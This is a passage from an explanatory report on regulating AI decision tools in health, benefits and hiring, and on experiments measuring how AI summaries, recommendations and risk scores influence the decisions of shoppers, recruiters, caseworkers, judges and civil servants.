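When a product has several functions, Congress bars FDA from regulating the exempt ones, but FDA may consider how they affect a device function it is reviewing. This is nearly the reverse of the European Commission's approach, which would assess connected tools as one system. The US approach suits a records system with a separate sepsis module, but a chatbot has no separate module to review because one model produces every answer.

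The fourth criterion is also harder to apply to a language model. The chatbot can cite a guideline and explain how the patient fits it, and a doctor can check both. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and it may leave out a fact that should have changed the recommendation. A good citation may be enough if the statute requires only a basis that the doctor can verify, but few language models could qualify if it requires the model's actual reasons.

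The decision-support exclusion covers only advice to professionals, so it does not apply to chatbots that patients use themselves. The argument is then about intended use. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care. The safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

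Weissman and colleagues suggest either better ways to confine a model to an approved use or a new authorisation for general decision support. They also mention authorising companies instead of individual products, but acknowledge that it is uncertain how well this would ensure safety. Confinement fits current law best, although their own experiment shows that it is difficult. A hospital could keep its chatbot exempt by having a second program detect urgent questions and pass them to a cleared tool or a human team. That program would need testing so that the FDA knows how many emergencies it misses.

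## Experiments on whether summaries and scores change human decisions

FDA can exempt software that advises a doctor if the doctor can check the basis for the advice. The European Commission's draft would exempt a summary of medical reports in a benefits case, and California's final rules do not cover a score that a competent manager weighs with other evidence. These exemptions assume that a person who sees the output still decides independently. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption on shoppers, recruiters, caseworkers and judges, with very different results.

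### A measure of influence

An output's influence is the difference it makes to a decision when everything else about the case stays the same:

influence = P(decision with output A) − P(decision with output B)

Here P is the probability of a particular decision, such as approval, and A and B are two outputs about the same case. B can also be no output.

Suppose a benefits office takes 100 closed files and prepares two summaries of each, A and B, both accurate but with different emphases. One group of officials decides the files with summary A and approves 40. Another group decides the same files with summary B and approves 31. The influence is 40% − 31% = 9 percentage points.

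This is a net figure. Summary A may have turned nine refusals into approvals, or fifteen refusals into approvals and six approvals into refusals. The average influence can therefore be zero even if the output changed some decisions.

The 9-point difference could also be due to chance, because officials disagree with each other even when they read the same summary. If we treat the two groups as separate samples, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The office would need roughly 440 decisions with each summary to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 9 points.

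A tool that strongly influences decisions is hard to describe as merely preparatory, whether its effects are good or bad. Such influence can be good, since a correct warning ought to change decisions.

### The same care needs in a man and a woman

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether language models summarize the same needs differently for men and women. The study used short descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020.

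Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each description with the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and dropped pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. This left 617 pairs.

Four models then summarized both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019.

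Gemma described women's needs as milder than men's. In one pair of summaries, it described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same person's gender was changed to female, it described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Across all its summaries, Gemma used words about physical health 5% more often for men than for women, and words about mental health 8% more often. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

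BART and T5 also treated some pairs differently, but without a consistent tendency to play down women's needs. Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

Gemma's differences came mostly from omissions. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. An inspector who checked each sentence of a woman's summary against her file might therefore find nothing false in it, even though it made her sound healthier than she was.

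Rickman measured only the summaries. No care manager used them to allocate help, so we don't know whether any woman would have received less. Some of the differences were probably harmless. For example, Gemma began women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes" more often than men's. Rickman expects differences in tone to affect how urgent a case seems, and doubts that meeting the person would entirely correct the first impression.

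The models are also small and now old, and none of the descriptions was longer than 500 words. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 may be the more lasting result, because it means an office cannot assume that a summary tool is neutral just because a similar product was.

### How readers respond to summaries

The closest experiments on readers concern shopping. Alessa, Somane and colleagues found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that language models changed the sentiment of the text they summarized in about 26% of cases. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that 70 people read either product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews.

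The influence was 32 percentage points, from 52% to 84%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, which understates the effect, because 84% is about 62% more than 52%. But 70 people is a small sample, and saying you would buy a headlamp is less of a commitment than refusing somebody a benefit.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the research, that about 6% of summaries noticeably favoured the beginning of the source. In a benefits file, such a summary could give too much weight to whatever the first doctor wrote.

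In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a summary from that of the reviews behind it. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants read each product's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers had reversed the judgments in some of Amazon's real summaries, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow".

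The researchers estimated that a summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had the most effect. When people read the summary first, a negative one moved their attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by 0.3.

The reviews influenced people about equally whether they read them first or second, and when the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This gives the Commission some support, because a case handler who opens the medical reports after reading the summary can apparently still correct a wrong first impression.

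Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Officials may therefore misjudge how much they rely on a summary when an authority asks them.

A summary's position on the page may matter less than what people read first. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that moving a summary from the top to the middle of a search results page had no significant effect on how much people trusted it. But trust is a poor measure of influence, and people can skip straight to a summary in the middle of a page.

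### Recommendations about job applicants and borrowers

A recommendation might have more influence than a summary, and one experiment found a very large effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified and had similarly good work histories. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and helped hide the study's purpose.

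The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In the moderate conditions, they based the strength of the racial bias on tests of real language models. In the severe conditions, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
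|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, switching the AI from one severe bias to the other changed the probability that participants favoured White candidates by 81 percentage points, and switching between the moderate biases changed it by 50. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants' probability of favouring White candidates was about 45 points lower than without AI.

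These figures are probably near the upper limit. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the advice and could easily use it to break a tie. No real jobs were at stake either. But employers with hundreds of applicants often do have to choose between similar people.

Human review is also usual in hiring. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem the researchers found.

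Professionals were much harder to influence in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In summer 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

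The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI;
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality;
- 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

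The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If the effect is symmetrical, reversing the grades would change that figure by about 10 percentage points. Part of the change would reflect the applicants' own qualities, which participants could also see. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is good. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

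But the grades changed which applicants succeeded. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model, this preference disappeared, and with the generic model, they favoured men. They were about equally likely to follow either model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

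A small influence can have large effects when it pushes many decisions in the same direction. Suppose employers choose between a man and a woman 10,000 times in total, and a tool raises the man's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points each time. About 500 jobs that would have gone to women would go to men instead, but no employer would notice anything unusual in its own few decisions.

Several differences between the two experiments could each explain part of the large gap in their results, so the cause is hard to identify. The European participants were professionals, had money at stake, saw real differences between applicants and knew how the AI weighed each characteristic. The American participants had a strict time limit and saw equally good candidates.

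### Caseworkers with a chatbot

For an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food benefits. These caseworkers do not decide who qualifies, but a client may never apply if they wrongly tell her she is ineligible.

The 125 caseworkers each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. Of these caseworkers, 31 had no help and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

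On the 35 questions where the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers answered 38% correctly without help, 73% with a correct suggestion, and about 20% with a wrong one. Changing only the suggestion, from wrong to correct, therefore raised the chance of a right answer by about 53 percentage points.

A wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two thirds even on the easy questions, which most of them could answer unaided. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation of 0.04).

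However, the best chatbots raised caseworkers' overall accuracy from 49% to 76%. Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Because they accepted too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many correct ones, simply telling them to trust the chatbot less would not have helped.

Software can also affect officials' work without suggesting any answer. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that compared case lists from managers with lists from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases that analysts finished on time by 5 percentage points. Separately, suggested completion dates raised that share by about 4 percentage points.

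These results concern timing, not whether the agency penalised anyone. But assigning work and setting dates are among the most clerical tasks software does, and both affected when cases ended. A difference of a few points could matter a great deal to a person waiting for sickness benefit.

### Judges and civil servants who resist advice

The best evidence that people can make decisions independently of a score comes from courts. Some American judges see a score that estimates a defendant's risk of missing a hearing or being arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on detention and sentencing decisions.

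The first randomized field trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that judges received the score in some cases and not in others over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend about as often as they did without it.

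The comparison suggests that judges would often have reached the same decision without the score. The score may still have had some influence, because a trial of 1,891 cases can miss a difference of three or four points, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Less rigorous studies suggest a larger effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies in which the odds of incarceration with risk tools were 0.63 times the odds without them. If 40% of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that reduction in the odds would lower the share to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

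Judges may also become less responsive to automated sentencing recommendations with experience. In research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, the recommendations' influence fell over time. Critics of human review usually fear the opposite, that people will gradually stop checking the software.

Overriding the software does not always improve a decision. In a study of 62 judges, one group made better decisions than the algorithm by using additional information about the case. Other judges gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

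Civil servants have also resisted advice in experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias by comparing how people responded to similar advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no evidence of it in three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The advice may still have affected decisions, since people may defer to an expert too.

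In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, which the researchers call selective adherence. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually careful.

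Selective adherence is a problem for any rule that relies on a reviewer's independence. An official who accepts a fraud flag only when it confirms her suspicion may disagree with the software often enough to look independent, but the flag can still give her a reason to refuse people she already distrusted. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment was more reassuring, as participants' prejudices affected their choices no more with AI than without it.

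### What raises or lowers influence

**Time and workload.** Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite earlier research in which workload affected how people responded to automated advice. The newer experiments provide limited evidence on this. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, so they could not measure the effect of a longer review. Four minutes is also far longer than the 1.2 seconds per refusal reported at Cigna.

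A tool does not always save time that people could spend checking its output. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it.

**Training and experience.** In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. But the caseworkers' years of experience correlated only weakly with their accuracy. Practice at the particular task, with feedback on which answers were right, may help more than general experience. The European professionals complained that they rarely got such feedback.

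In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults decisions designed to trigger common biases. Some had no AI, some could click for AI advice, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports that AI could reduce bias, but that its effect depended on the design of the advice and the type of bias. Two offices that use the same model could therefore have different results.

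**Freedom to disagree.** In most of these experiments, participants could reject the AI's advice without explaining why, whereas an employee may have to write a justification or answer to a manager who counts exceptions. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Judges have much more freedom to disagree, which may be one reason the scores influence them so little.

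### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory experiments can overstate how much a tool influences decisions in an office. Researchers often include many wrong outputs to have enough to study, while a good commercial tool may make few mistakes. Office staff may also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline despite good results in a controlled trial.

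Experiments can also understate how much summaries and scores change decisions. Participants know they are in a study and usually finish within an hour, while an official may handle thousands of files with the same tool. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often were slightly more likely to agree with it again.

To estimate how many people a tool affects, an office has to combine the tool's influence on decisions with how often it makes mistakes and how often staff catch them. Suppose a tool summarizes 10,000 benefits files and leaves out an important fact in 3% of them, or 300. Officials open the original reports in 60% of those cases and find the missing fact, which leaves 120 cases where they miss it. If an omission raises the chance of refusal by 25 percentage points, about 30 people lose a benefit because of the summary.

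If the caseload grows and officials open the originals only 10% of the time, the omission remains in 270 cases and about 68 people lose a benefit. The software, its intended purpose and its legal tier are unchanged.

The figures are invented, but an office could measure the real ones using closed files. It would randomly give each official one of two accurate summaries or the original reports alone, then record which documents they opened.
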